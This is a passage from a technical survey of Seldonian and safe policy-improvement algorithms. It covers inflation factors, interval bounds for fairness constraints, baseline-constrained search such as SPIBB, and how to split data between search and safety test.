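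When the loss and the constraint conflict, simple gradient descent can swing back and forth across the edge of the region where solutions are predicted to pass. The Seldonian Toolkit therefore uses Adam, a form of gradient descent with momentum, which means that each step partly continues the previous ones. Its developers report that this reduced the swings in every problem they had tried. In the toolkit's examples, the search starts from the unconstrained fit, as Powell's method does in UMass Amherst's code.

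Gradients also require the forecast bound to change smoothly with θ. A classifier's labels don't, because a small change in θ flips a few of them between 0 and 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. *Variants*, the documentation of a small Seldonian code project, describes one solution, which is to use the probability of each label during the search. If the test still counts labels, the search and the test measure slightly different things. Two groups can have the same average probability of a positive label but different shares of people above the cut-off, so a candidate may fail because of this mismatch, which no inflation factor was meant to cover.

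The same project has a version of the multiplier method that needs less computation. It computes one multiplier at the starting point, from the ratio of the two gradients, and then minimises the total with Powell's method. Because the multiplier stays fixed, it is only a penalty weight, and the search can end at a candidate that is not predicted to pass the test. The return rate therefore depends on how well the initial weight was chosen.

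There is little direct evidence on which optimiser gets more solutions through the test. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* repeats an experiment from the 2019 *Science* paper, using multipliers instead of the original black-box search. The task is to predict from entrance exams whether a student's grade average will be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The tutorial's version needed slightly less data to return a solution every time, and *Tutorial E* suggests that the optimiser is the likely reason. But it also used logistic regression instead of a linear classifier, and ran 50 trials per data size instead of 250. Either change could easily account for such a small difference.

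The search takes the most computation, whichever optimiser the designer chooses. Thomas and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the computation in their regression algorithms, and left open whether it can be made much faster.

### Constraints built from several quantities

So far g has been a single average. Many constraints aren't. One common fairness rule requires the rate of positive decisions in each group to be at least 80% of the rate in the other:

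g(θ) = 0.8 − min(r_A/r_B, r_B/r_A)

No single applicant supplies an unbiased estimate of a ratio of rates, so the t formula doesn't apply to g directly. Giguere (2021) solves this in the doctoral thesis *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* by computing confidence intervals for the parts of g. The user types the formula, and the program breaks it into a tree whose leaves are simple averages. If there are k averages, the program computes a confidence interval for each at level 1 − δ/k, so that all k intervals contain their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. It then combines the intervals step by step up the tree. The upper end of the final interval is the upper bound on g.

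The combination rules assume the worst case at each step. If v₁ lies in [a₁, b₁] and v₂ in [a₂, b₂], then

v₁ + v₂ lies in [a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂]

v₁ − v₂ lies in [a₁ − b₂, b₁ − a₂]

For a ratio of positive numbers, the lowest value is a₁/b₂ and the highest is b₁/a₂. Suppose the positive rates are 0.45 and 0.50, each with an interval of ±0.03. The measured ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8, but its lower limit is 0.42/0.53 = 0.79, so the model fails.

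The bounds become loose for two reasons. The first is the division of δ, which widens every interval. The second is that the rules treat the parts as if they could all take their worst values at once. If two quantities both lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal, their difference is zero, but the rules allow it to be as large as 1. (Giguere gives this example with a stray minus sign and a bound of 2.)

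In the applicant example, with 4,000 people from each group and ŷ = x, pairing gives a half-width of 0.044 on the gap. Separate intervals for the two groups' mean errors, each at level 1 − δ/2, have half-widths of 0.035, which the subtraction rule adds to get 0.071. The search doubles this to 0.142, so no line is predicted to pass. The company would need about 20,000 applicants before any line could be predicted to pass, compared with about 7,700 if it pairs them.

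Pairing, however, discards everyone in the larger group who has no partner, and Giguere objects to this waste of data. With 7,200 people in group A and 800 in group B, the half-widths are nearly equal, at 0.098 for pairing and 0.106 for separate intervals. For a plain difference of two means, an ordinary two-sample interval is narrower than both, with a half-width of about 0.073. Interval arithmetic is most useful for ratios and other formulas that have no such direct interval.

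Giguere checked that the bounds hold, using a model that predicts reoffending and the records of 5,278 people convicted of crimes. He treated these people as the whole population so that he could compute the true g, then drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each. For all five fairness definitions, at least 95% of the bounds were above the true value. For equalized odds, which adds up the differences between groups in two error rates, even the t-based bound was well above the true value. Because the model was the same throughout, the experiment measures how often the bounds hold and how tight they are, but not how often a search would find a candidate that passes the safety test.

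*Variants* describes two ways to avoid some of the looseness. A constant such as the 0.8 needs no interval, so the program shouldn't assign any of δ to it. If the same quantity appears three times in the formula with allowances of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, the program can compute one interval with an allowance of 7δ/8 and use it in all three places.

Ratios cause another difficulty for the search, because a ratio has no finite bound when the interval for its denominator includes zero. Suppose a group's positive rate is 0.05 ± 0.03. The test divides by a value between 0.02 and 0.08, but RobinHood doubles the width of the intervals at the ends of the branches during the search, so the denominator ranges from −0.01 to 0.11. The forecast bound is then infinite or undefined, although the test's bound would be finite, and the optimiser can't use the penalty to find a better solution. If the bound is undefined,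 the search can even count the solution as a forecast pass, because the check "bound > 0" returns false for undefined values in many programming languages.

### Why the factor is 2

The factor of 2 has no derivation. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* calls the doubling a hack and lists a more principled way to predict the test result among the open problems. No published experiment seems to compare different factors on the same task, so nobody has measured how much of the algorithms' success depends on the doubling.

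The table gives a rough calculation for the applicant example, assuming a 20/80 split, normally distributed estimates and a search that always stops at its forecast limit. The squared error is for a typical candidate. The return rates differ a little from those for a one-sided constraint because each side of the limit gets δ/2.

| Inflation factor | Return rate, 10,000 applicants | Squared error | Return rate, 100,000 applicants | Squared error |
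|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.95 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 1.41 | 61% | 0.96 | 64% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.99 | 81% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.00 | 96% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.00 | over 99% | 0.96 |

With 100,000 applicants, raising the factor from 2 to 3 cuts the rate of NSF from one in five to one in twenty-five and raises squared error by only 0.01. Most users would accept that tradeoff. With 10,000 applicants, the same change achieves almost nothing, because at a factor of 3 no line is predicted to pass and the search can only propose the line that looks safest.

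That makes a large factor fairly harmless here, but only because the score still ranks solutions by their forecast bound when all of them fail. The search then ignores performance. For a line, this worsens performance by 0.01. For a model with many parameters, the safest-looking solution could be close to useless, such as a classifier that treats all groups alike by giving everyone the same label.

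A more principled factor would depend on how the data are divided, because the error in the search's own estimate depends on n_c, which doesn't appear in the doubled width. *Variants* therefore replaces the doubled width with the sum of two widths, one computed with n_s and one with n_c. This is the same as an inflation factor of 1 + √(n_s/n_c), which is 2 when the two parts are equal, about 2.2 for a 40/60 split and 3 for a 20/80 split. So the usual 2 is sensible for equal parts but rather low for the 20/80 split that Thomas and colleagues used. The project's documentation gives no results for the change.

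The factor's effect also depends on δ, which is unjustified because the noise in the candidate data does not. Multiplying the test's half-width by the factor creates a margin that shrinks as δ increases. With a one-sided constraint, a 40/60 split and a factor of 2, the chance of passing is 93% at δ = 0.01, 85% at δ = 0.05 and 70% at δ = 0.2. A user who relaxes δ to get more solutions loses part of the benefit, because the search then chooses candidates closer to the limit.

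The type of bound matters even more. In the applicant example, the half-width of Hoeffding's bound is about twelve times that of the t bound, so inflating it by even a small percentage adds a generous margin. With correctly counted pairs, a factor of 1.2 would give about a 98% chance of passing once the company has enough data for the inflated prediction to be a pass. That takes about 153,000 pairs in the safety data, compared with about 212,000 for a factor of √2, so the larger factor mostly delays the first solution here.

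Adding a penalty to the search objective can also create a margin. One of the preprint's regression algorithms adds λ times the measured gap to the squared error, where λ is a fixed weight that the user chooses. A smaller gap therefore improves the objective even for lines already predicted to pass. On the Brazilian student data, where the limit was 0.05, Thomas and colleagues measured a gap of 0.03 both without the penalty and with λ = 0.1, and a gap of 0.00 with λ = 1. On the synthetic applicants, however, the penalty made no visible difference to the return rate at any data size.

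## Limiting how far the search may move from a baseline

Inflating the forecast raises the margin a solution needs, but the search still compares just as many solutions, so the estimate for the one it picks is still too good. The designer can reduce this bias directly by limiting the search to fewer solutions. For policies, a natural choice is to keep only those close to the policy already in use.

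Thomas and colleagues did this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, their 2015 paper on learning policies from recorded trajectories. Each trajectory is a complete run of decisions with the rewards that followed. A policy's expected return is its expected total reward per trajectory, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy counts as safe if its expected return is at least ρ₋, a level the user sets, so g is ρ₋ minus the expected return.

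### Mixing the new policy with the old one

Write π₀ for the current policy and π(a|s) for the probability that a policy π takes action a in state s. The search may only propose mixtures of the form

μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s)

The search can choose any π, but α is fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the only candidate is the baseline π₀, and with α = 1, there is no limit on how far the search may move from it.

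Suppose α = 0.5 and π₀ takes some action with probability 0.4. If π never takes it, the mixture takes it with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If π always takes it, the mixture does so with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Whatever the search finds, the probability stays between 0.2 and 0.7, so it can move at most halfway from 0.4 towards 0 or 1.

Thomas and colleagues describe this as regularisation, the usual defence against overfitting. Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty for complex models, such as those with large weights. Here "complexity" means distance from π₀, and a hard limit replaces the penalty. (The KL penalty in language model training also measures distance from an existing model.)

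### Why distant policies fail more often

The safety data come from running π₀, but the test evaluates μ, so the algorithm reweights the recorded outcomes by importance sampling, as described earlier. It multiplies each trajectory's return by the product of μ(a|s)/π₀(a|s) over all its steps. If μ takes some action that π₀ never takes, the resulting estimate is too low.

Because the weight is a product, it can vary widely. Suppose each trajectory has ten decisions, and π always takes an action that π₀ takes with probability 0.4. With α = 1, a trajectory has a nonzero weight only if all ten recorded actions match π's. This happens about once in 9,500 trajectories, and the weight is then about 9,500. With α = 0.5, each match multiplies the weight by 1.75 and each mismatch by 0.5, so the weights range from 0.001 to 269.

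The table gives rough chances of passing the t test at δ = 0.05 when ρ₋ is 0.5 and the returns have a standard deviation of 0.3. The assumed expected returns are 0.5 for π₀ and 0.8 for π, and a mixture of the two is assumed to get a proportional share of the gain.

| α | Range for an action with probability 0.4 | Standard deviation of the weight | Gain | Chance of passing, 800 safety trajectories | Chance of passing, 8,000 |
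|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36–0.46 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 72% | over 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.30–0.55 | 1.2 | 0.075 | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.20–0.70 | 4.8 | 0.15 | 44% | over 99% |
| 1 | 0–1 | 98 | 0.30 | practically 0 | about 1% |

A very small α also does badly with 800 trajectories. Since ρ₋ is the baseline's own performance, π₀ has g = 0 and would pass only 5% of the time. A policy that barely differs from π₀ would pass only slightly more often.

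Selection bias makes a large α worse than it appears in the table. With α near 1, a few heavily weighted trajectories determine each estimate, and the search can choose π to match the ones that happened to end well. With a small α, every candidate gives every trajectory a weight near 1. The candidates' estimates then share most of their errors, so the search has little opportunity to pick a candidate that looks better than the others by luck.

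Mixing helps here because there are many decisions in a row. With only one decision, the gain and the noise in the measured gain both shrink in proportion to α, so mixing does not make an improvement over π₀ any easier to prove. Even then, mixing can help with a constraint that the baseline meets comfortably. If π₀ has g = −0.2 and π has g = 0.05, an even mixture has g = −0.075.

### Choosing α by cross-validation

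The right α depends on the problem and the amount of data, so Thomas and colleagues use the candidate data to choose it. For each α it tries, the algorithm divides the candidate data into k equal parts, where k is 20 or half the number of trajectories, whichever is smaller. It searches for the best mixture on all but one part, then evaluates that mixture on the part left out, using the same score that the search maximises.

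The algorithm repeats this for each part, averages the k scores and keeps the α with the highest average. It then runs a final search with that α on all the candidate data. A policy with a good estimate due to luck in one set of trajectories tends to score badly on held-out trajectories, so the procedure penalises values of α that allow too much overfitting. None of these steps uses the safety data, so the guarantee still holds.

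The method has two weaknesses. With 400 trajectories and the paper's 20/80 split, the candidate data contain 80 trajectories and each part contains only four, which is very little data for predicting the result of a safety test on the other 320. The method also needs up to 20 searches for every value of α, and the searches already took the most computation.

### Results on three problems

Thomas and colleagues ran their experiments with δ = 0.05 and set ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. They compared three lower bounds on the expected return:

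- A concentration inequality, which caps very large weighted returns and holds without any assumption about the shape of their distribution.
- Student's t.
- BCa, a bootstrap bound that corrects for bias and skewness.

To check the bounds alone, they drew samples from a skewed distribution 100,000 times at sizes from 20 to 2,000. The concentration bound never failed. The t bound's failure rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while BCa's stayed near 5% at every size.

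The concentration bound gains its reliability by being wide. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of its terms alone subtracts at least 0.22 from the estimate when the safety data contain 40 trajectories. With 720 trajectories, the same term can be as small as 0.012.

On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the algorithm without cross-validation never changed the policy when it used the concentration bound and had 50 trajectories, but it found improvements with 900. Thomas and colleagues report that cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400, but they give no plot or return rate for that result. They also show the version without cross-validation only at 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, so it may have needed fewer than 900. Cross-validation probably does reduce the number of trajectories needed, but the size of the reduction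 is uncertain.

With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy without any limit on the search. The other results come from a repeated version of the algorithm, which collects new data with each policy it accepts. It was tested on Mountain Car, a 4 × 4 gridworld and a digital marketing problem, built from a large company's data, of choosing advertisements for visitors to a web page. Cross-validation gave an early advantage on small data sets, and BCa could find improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. Using cross-validation for the whole run took much longer and added little, so the algorithm switched it off after the first improvement.

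The rate of unsafe returns was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on the other two problems, although the marketing results average only ten trials. These low rates are reassuring, but they are not a direct check of the single-test algorithm because they come from the repeated version, which reuses some safety data and so lacks the strict guarantee.

### Following the baseline only where data are thin

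A single α limits every action equally, however much data there is about it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that restricts the new policy only where data are scarce. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value in a model fitted to the data.

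Suppose the baseline takes four actions in some state with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the data contain them 40, 30, 20 and 4 times. With a threshold of 10, the fourth action keeps its probability of 0.1, and whichever of the other three looks best gets the remaining 0.9. A mixture with α = 0.5 could raise the first action only to 0.7, but it could raise the fourth to 0.55 based on four records.

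SPIBB has no safety test and never returns NSF. If it lacks data everywhere, it returns the baseline. Its guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline. For a chosen ζ, the theory suggests a threshold of

N = (8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(2SA·2^S / δ)

where V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 8.2 million records of every action in every state. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20, which makes the guarantee far too weak to be useful. The case for SPIBB in practice therefore rests on experiments.

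Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials per setting and measured both the overall average and the average over the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, SPIBB mostly stayed above the baseline even in its worst runs. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* was also nearly safe but improved less. This comparison needs care because the version shown was the one that performed best, and it used δ = 0.9, which is far too lax for a real safety test. They attribute its weakness to importance sampling, which can need exponentially more data as trajectories get longer. SPIBB avoids this problem by evaluating policies in a fitted model, but it depends on that model having the right states.

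A fixed threshold treats 9 records very differently from 11. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget, and reports both better average performance and better safety than SPIBB at a threshold of 10. In each state, the policy must satisfy

Σ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s,a) is a bound on the model's error for that action. With ε = 0.1, the policy can move a probability of 0.5 between two actions whose error bounds are both 0.1. If one of the bounds is 0.5, it can move only 0.17.

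*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) extends the budget to several objectives and requires the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on any of them. The paper compares this method with a multi-objective version of the 2015 algorithm that uses importance sampling and a t bound. On 100 random grids with pits to avoid and δ = 0.1, both methods kept failure rates below 10%, while a search that simply added up the rewards failed often at every data size. With a well-tuned ε, the budget method improved on the baseline by more than the importance-sampling method did with the same amount of data.

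The importance-sampling method, as printed, uses the bound from the safety data during the search. Taken literally, this would let the search select policies that pass the safety test, which is the error that splitting the data is meant to prevent. The experiments may have used an ordinary single test instead.

### Extensions since 2025

SPIBB can change little until many actions reach the threshold. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools records from actions known to share the same unknown probabilities, such as a single chance of slipping that applies all over a grid. In two test problems, this cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100. But one wrong estimate then affects many states, and in three problems the worst of 1,024 runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold reduced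 these losses. All the losses were within the limit set by the theory, but for one problem that limit was about 2,895 units of return, which is too loose to give much assurance.

Copying the baseline is also unsafe wherever the baseline itself is unsafe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which removes actions that carry too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state, including actions the baseline takes. The method puts an interval around each estimated transition probability and computes the risk for the worst case within the intervals. Across 1,000 runs per setting on four problems, the shield generally improved average and worst-case performance when data were scarce. In the largest problem, a version of Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The method requires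 knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. If no action in a state is safe enough, the shield allows the ones closest to the risk limit, and the guarantee no longer covers that state.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers problems with one decision per person, such as whether to give a treatment. The algorithm finds a set of policies with nearly the best estimated value and keeps the baseline for people on whom these policies disagree. It then runs a safety test on the resulting policy, using held-out data.

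Staying close to the baseline can help even with a single decision, because people whose treatment doesn't change drop out of the comparison. Suppose a candidate changes the treatment of 40% of patients, but only half of them benefit and the rest are unaffected. Returning the unaffected patients to their baseline treatment keeps the whole gain and narrows the test's confidence interval by about 30%.

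In simulations at δ = 0.05, Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstaining method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm and with a plain search followed by the same kind of test. The plain search did best with 500 records or fewer. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often and made the largest gains, while keeping its error rate at or below 5%. So with one decision per person, staying near the baseline didn't help on the smallest data sets, where it had helped most on Mountain Car.

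*Conformal Policy Control* limits the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe policy, which also keeps the importance weights small. The method starts with a cautious limit and relaxes it as long as the estimated risk has been acceptable at every limit tried so far. It guarantees only the expected rate of violations, so it does not replace a test with a set δ.

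### What staying close costs

A mixture keeps part of the baseline's behaviour, including its mistakes. In the table above, α = 0.25 gives the best chance of passing with 800 trajectories but gives up three quarters of the possible gain. SPIBB can make much larger changes where it has data, but it cannot adopt an action that the baseline never takes. The data contain no records of such an action, so the new policy copies the baseline's probability of zero.

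Staying close to the baseline gives up more improvement when the baseline is poor. Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was only slightly better than acting at random, an ordinary algorithm with no safeguards did better on average on small data sets and was safe, since almost any change was an improvement.

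Satija and colleagues also applied their methods to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, scoring 100 for a patient who survived and −100 for one who died. The clinicians' policy scored 64.8. A search for survival alone reached an estimated 97.7, but it used rare treatments about twice as much as the clinicians did. The budget method, which was not allowed to increase the use of rare treatments, reached 66.1. The same method reached 86.8 when the objective also penalised rare treatments, so the choice of objective explains much of the gap between 66.1 and 97.7.

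The gap between 97.7 and 66.1 probably overstates the loss, because both figures are estimates from old records and a search without limits favours policies that such estimates overrate. The policy from the unlimited search also looked clinically doubtful. In 722 of the 750 patient states, the clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), yet this policy recommended them in 562 of those 722 states. The budget method's policy that scored 86.8 recommended them in 93.

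A user who can collect new data may recover some of the missed improvement by taking several small steps, each measured from the latest policy. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that keeping each update within a suitable neighbourhood of the current policy gives steady improvement. Their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods on 57 Atari games. Games can supply fresh data after every update, which is not possible for a hospital with a fixed set of records.

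## Dividing the data between the search and the test

Before running any of these searches, the user has to decide how much data to use for the search and how much to keep for the test, because each record can be used for only one. Keeping more data for the test narrows its confidence interval, so a candidate can pass with a smaller margin. Using more for the search makes its estimates more accurate, so the candidate is more likely to have the margin it appears to have.

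Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for the search in 2015 and in the 2017 preprint. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) used 40% for the search in its algorithm, RobinHood. The tutorial from UMass Amherst also uses 40%, and calls the best split an open question. A much smaller share can be enough if little has to be decided before the test. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) used only 583 patient trajectories (5%) to set the parameters of its hypotheses, and kept 11,094 for the tests.

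### Calculating the best split

The simplified setting used earlier, with one constraint, normal errors and no selection bias, gives a first answer. Suppose the user wants a 90% chance of passing. The candidate's measured margin on the candidate data then has to be at least

σ [ z/√n_s + 1.28 √(1/n_s + 1/n_c) ]

The first term is the half-width that the test adds to its estimate. The second allows for errors in both estimates of g, and 1.28 is the 90% quantile of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the results in units of σ for 1,000 records and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the required margin as an inflation factor.

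| Candidate/safety data | Test's half-width | Allowance for errors | Required margin | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/95 | 0.053 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 4.5 |
| 20/80 | 0.058 | 0.101 | 0.159 | 2.7 |
| 36/64 | 0.065 | 0.084 | 0.149 | 2.3 |
| 40/60 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.150 | 2.2 |
| 50/50 | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.155 | 2.1 |
| 60/40 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 2.0 |
| 80/20 | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.218 | 1.9 |

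The required margin is smallest when about 36% of the data is candidate data, and any share between 25% and 50% keeps it within 4% of that minimum. Using 20% candidate data instead of 40% requires a 6% larger margin, which the user could offset by collecting 13% more data.

The best share for the search is the same for any σ and any total amount of data, because every term shrinks at the same rate as the data grow. It changes with the width of the bound, falling to 33% at δ = 0.01 and rising to 41% at δ = 0.2. With Hoeffding's bound in the applicant example, the test's interval is so wide that the search should get only about 12%. The 20/80 split in the 2017 preprint was therefore close to ideal for the Hoeffding version of the algorithm, but gave the search a little too little data for the t version.

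### What the calculation leaves out

Selection bias favours giving the search a larger share of the data, because more search data makes the winner's estimate less inflated. In the near-worst case from earlier, with a hundred equally safe candidates whose errors are independent, the best split is about 50/50. A 20/80 split would then need about 40% more data to work with the same margin. Real candidates share most of their errors, so the best search share for them should be closer to 36%.

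The calculation also assumes that the candidates already exist, although the search usually has to train them. A line with two parameters improves little with more data after the first few hundred people, but a tumour classifier trained on 200 scans may miss so many tumours that no amount of safety data would let it pass. For large models, the need for training data is probably a better reason than selection bias to give the search more data.

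Simulation can take all of this into account. In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, Yin and Small (2026) consider studies that use one part of the data to choose which health outcomes to test and the other part to test those outcomes. They add artificial treatment effects to real records, run the whole analysis at every split from 1% to 99%, and keep the split that finds the most true effects. They too expect a flat power curve, and accept any split that achieves at least 95% of the best power.

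Yin and Small recommend putting about 60% of the data into the planning part when the analysis limits the chance of any false finding, and about 90% when it limits the proportion of false findings. These shares are much larger than those in the table, perhaps because an outcome must pass a strict test in the planning part before it is tested again. The printed procedure defines the fraction it optimises as the analysis share, so the recommendations may be reversed. Although the numbers don't carry over to Seldonian algorithms, a company could use the same method to choose a split. It could try several on last year's applicants and use the best one this year, without using the new safety data to choose.

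*SNPL*, the 2025 paper by Cho, Pop and colleagues on learning and testing a policy with the same data, compares different splits for a Seldonian-style algorithm that it uses as a data-splitting baseline. On 1,000 synthetic records and a list of 2,500 policies, the algorithm returned a new policy in 51% of runs when the search used 25% of the data, 40% when it used half, and 21% when it used 75%.

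Some of this difference comes from the forecast, not the split. As printed, the search computes its interval from its own sample size instead of the test's. With a 25/75 split, the forecast interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the test's, which acts as a useful inflation factor. With a 75/25 split, it is only about 0.6 times as wide, so the search picks policies that are likely to fail the test. For a search that stops at its limit, this mistake alone would produce pass rates of roughly 70%, 50% and 30% with 25/75, 50/50 and 75/25 splits.

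### Drawing the split

The search data and the test data have to be independent, so related records belong in the same part. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025), a review of methods for grouped data, assigns whole clusters, such as all the students in a school, to one part or the other. *StepCOPS* (2026), which certifies language-model policies, splits the data by whole trajectory for the same reason. It also trains and freezes the policies and fixes every setting before the test begins.

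The order of the records also matters. UMass Amherst's code doesn't shuffle them, so the search gets the first 40% of the file. This is harmless for the tutorial's synthetic data. But if a company's file runs from the oldest applicant to the newest, the search will use older applicants and the test will use newer ones. If the file lists group A first, the candidate data may contain nobody from group B.

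The review also warns that both the selection and the later inference can vary a lot with the random split. After one candidate fails, reshuffling the data may therefore produce another that passes. Repeating the split until something passes breaks the guarantee, just as repeated tests on the same safety data do. The user should fix the split, including the random seed, before running the algorithm.

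### Choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting can waste information, because the candidate data also contain evidence about the safety of the chosen solution. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) illustrates this with two measurements of a quantity μ, each with standard deviation 1. A researcher estimates μ only if the first measurement exceeds 3. Data splitting discards the first measurement and gives a 95% interval of ±1.96 around the second.

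If μ is far above 3, the first measurement would almost certainly exceed 3, so the selection causes hardly any bias. Using both measurements would give ±1.39, so the split interval is 41% longer than it needs to be. If μ is far below 3, the first measurement adds almost no information after selection. Splitting therefore loses the most information when the search would have made the same choice on almost any sample.

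Algorithmic stability turns this idea into a guarantee. A randomised algorithm is ε-stable if replacing any one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This probability comes from the algorithm's own random noise, with the data held fixed. *SNPL* sets ε = γ/√n for a small constant γ. With 10,000 records and γ = 0.1, replacing one record changes the probability of choosing any given policy by at most about 0.1%.

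All the records together can still affect the choice, but only to a limited extent. If the bound would fail with probability p on fresh data, it fails on the reused data with probability at most

p · exp( γ²/2 + γ√(ln(2/β)/2) ) + β

for any β between 0 and 1. To keep the total at δ, the algorithm computes its bounds at the stricter level

δ′ = (δ − β) · exp( −γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/β)/2) )

and picks the β that makes δ′ largest. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, δ′ is about 0.081. With γ = 0.5, which allows the data more influence over the choice, it drops to about 0.035.

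The algorithm starts with a fixed list of policies. Each constraint compares an outcome with its value under the baseline, and a lower bound above zero means that the policy passes. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each policy, compute a lower bound for every constraint from all the data, and take the lowest one.
2. Add random noise to this number and keep the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. Stop after keeping η policies.
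3. Compute new bounds for the kept policies at level δ′, without noise, so that they hold for all of these policies at once.
4. Return the policy with the best estimated performance among those whose bounds are all above zero. If there are none, return the baseline.

The final bounds have to cover only η policies instead of the whole list. In the experiments η was 10.

### Results on text-message delivery

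Cho and colleagues tested *SNPL* on a randomised experiment at a large technology company, where the aim was to decide which users should get text messages. A new policy had to improve retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. The list had 2,949 policies, and the allowed error was 0.1. They compared *SNPL* with data splits that gave the search 25%, 50% or 75% of the data, and with a Bonferroni correction, which tests every policy on the list at a much stricter level.

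With bounds valid at any sample size, *SNPL* returned a new policy about four times as often as the best alternative at 8,000 records. At 12,000 records, it returned one in 99% of runs, compared with at most 34% for the others, and the expected gain in retention was 2.5 times as large. None of the policies it returned was unsafe. The figures are averages over 300 runs that resampled the same 13,000 or so records, and the "true" values of the policies were also estimates.

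*SNPL* still involved one split. The company had used nearly all of the full experiment's roughly 1.2 million records to build the list of policies, leaving the 13,000. The method avoided a second split, between choosing a policy from the list and testing it.

A second version of *SNPL* uses narrower bounds based on a normal approximation and a model of the outcomes. It needs far less data, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit. With 1,000 records it returned a policy about 50% more often than the best alternative. By 4,000, the Bonferroni method achieved a larger expected gain. *SNPL* still made no errors, but data splitting with the same kind of bounds shows the danger at small sizes. With 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies returned with a 75/25 split were unsafe. (That is a share of the returned policies, not of all runs, so it is not directly comparable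 with δ.)

### What the noise costs

The added noise makes the choice of policies more stable but less informed, and here it seems to have made the choice much less informed. With the printed settings and 12,000 records, the noise added to each policy's bound has an average size of at least 29, while the bounds themselves lie roughly between −1 and 1 because the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the noise to 0.1 would take about a billion records. If the experiments used these settings, the first two steps kept ten policies almost at random.

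This would explain why *SNPL* did so well on the text-message data. The company had built a list of good policies from over a million records, so ten random ones probably included several that could pass. It would also explain why *SNPL* returned a policy in only about 20% of runs on the synthetic data, compared with 51% for the 25/75 split and 54% for Bonferroni, because the list there contained cut-offs spread evenly over their whole range. Cho and colleagues attribute the weak result to the stronger signals in the synthetic data, for which they did not design the method. Either way, the text-message result is better evidence for testing a short list on all the data than for noisy selection.

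The stability theory behind *SNPL* comes from research on differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to protect the individuals in a data set. In *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, Zrnic and Jordan (2020) use the same research to correct confidence intervals after a data-driven choice. Their definition of stability is related but depends on the distribution of the data. They show how to convert a stability level into an equivalent data split. For a 95% interval and typical settings, a level of 1 widens the interval about as much as giving 43% of the data to the search. To choose among 100 options at that level, the algorithm must add noise that averages about seven standard errors in size. In their simulations of feature selection with 50 observations, noisy selection still found better features than a split with equally wide intervals. *Valid Selection among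 Conformal Sets* (2025) adapts their theory to choosing among several methods of making prediction ranges.

Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, point out that this approach centres the interval on the winner's estimate, which is too good on average, so the interval has to be wide enough to compensate for that bias. When the task was to pick the largest of many noisy values, even the narrowest valid interval with that centre was wider on average than an alternative interval based on the same noisy choice. In two other problems a narrower interval was possible in principle, but no known method could compute it.

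### Other ways to avoid a split

If the errors are normal with a known variance, the noise can produce two independent copies of the data. For each measurement y, the algorithm draws ζ from the same normal distribution as the error in y, and computes

y_search = y + cζ and y_test = y − ζ/c

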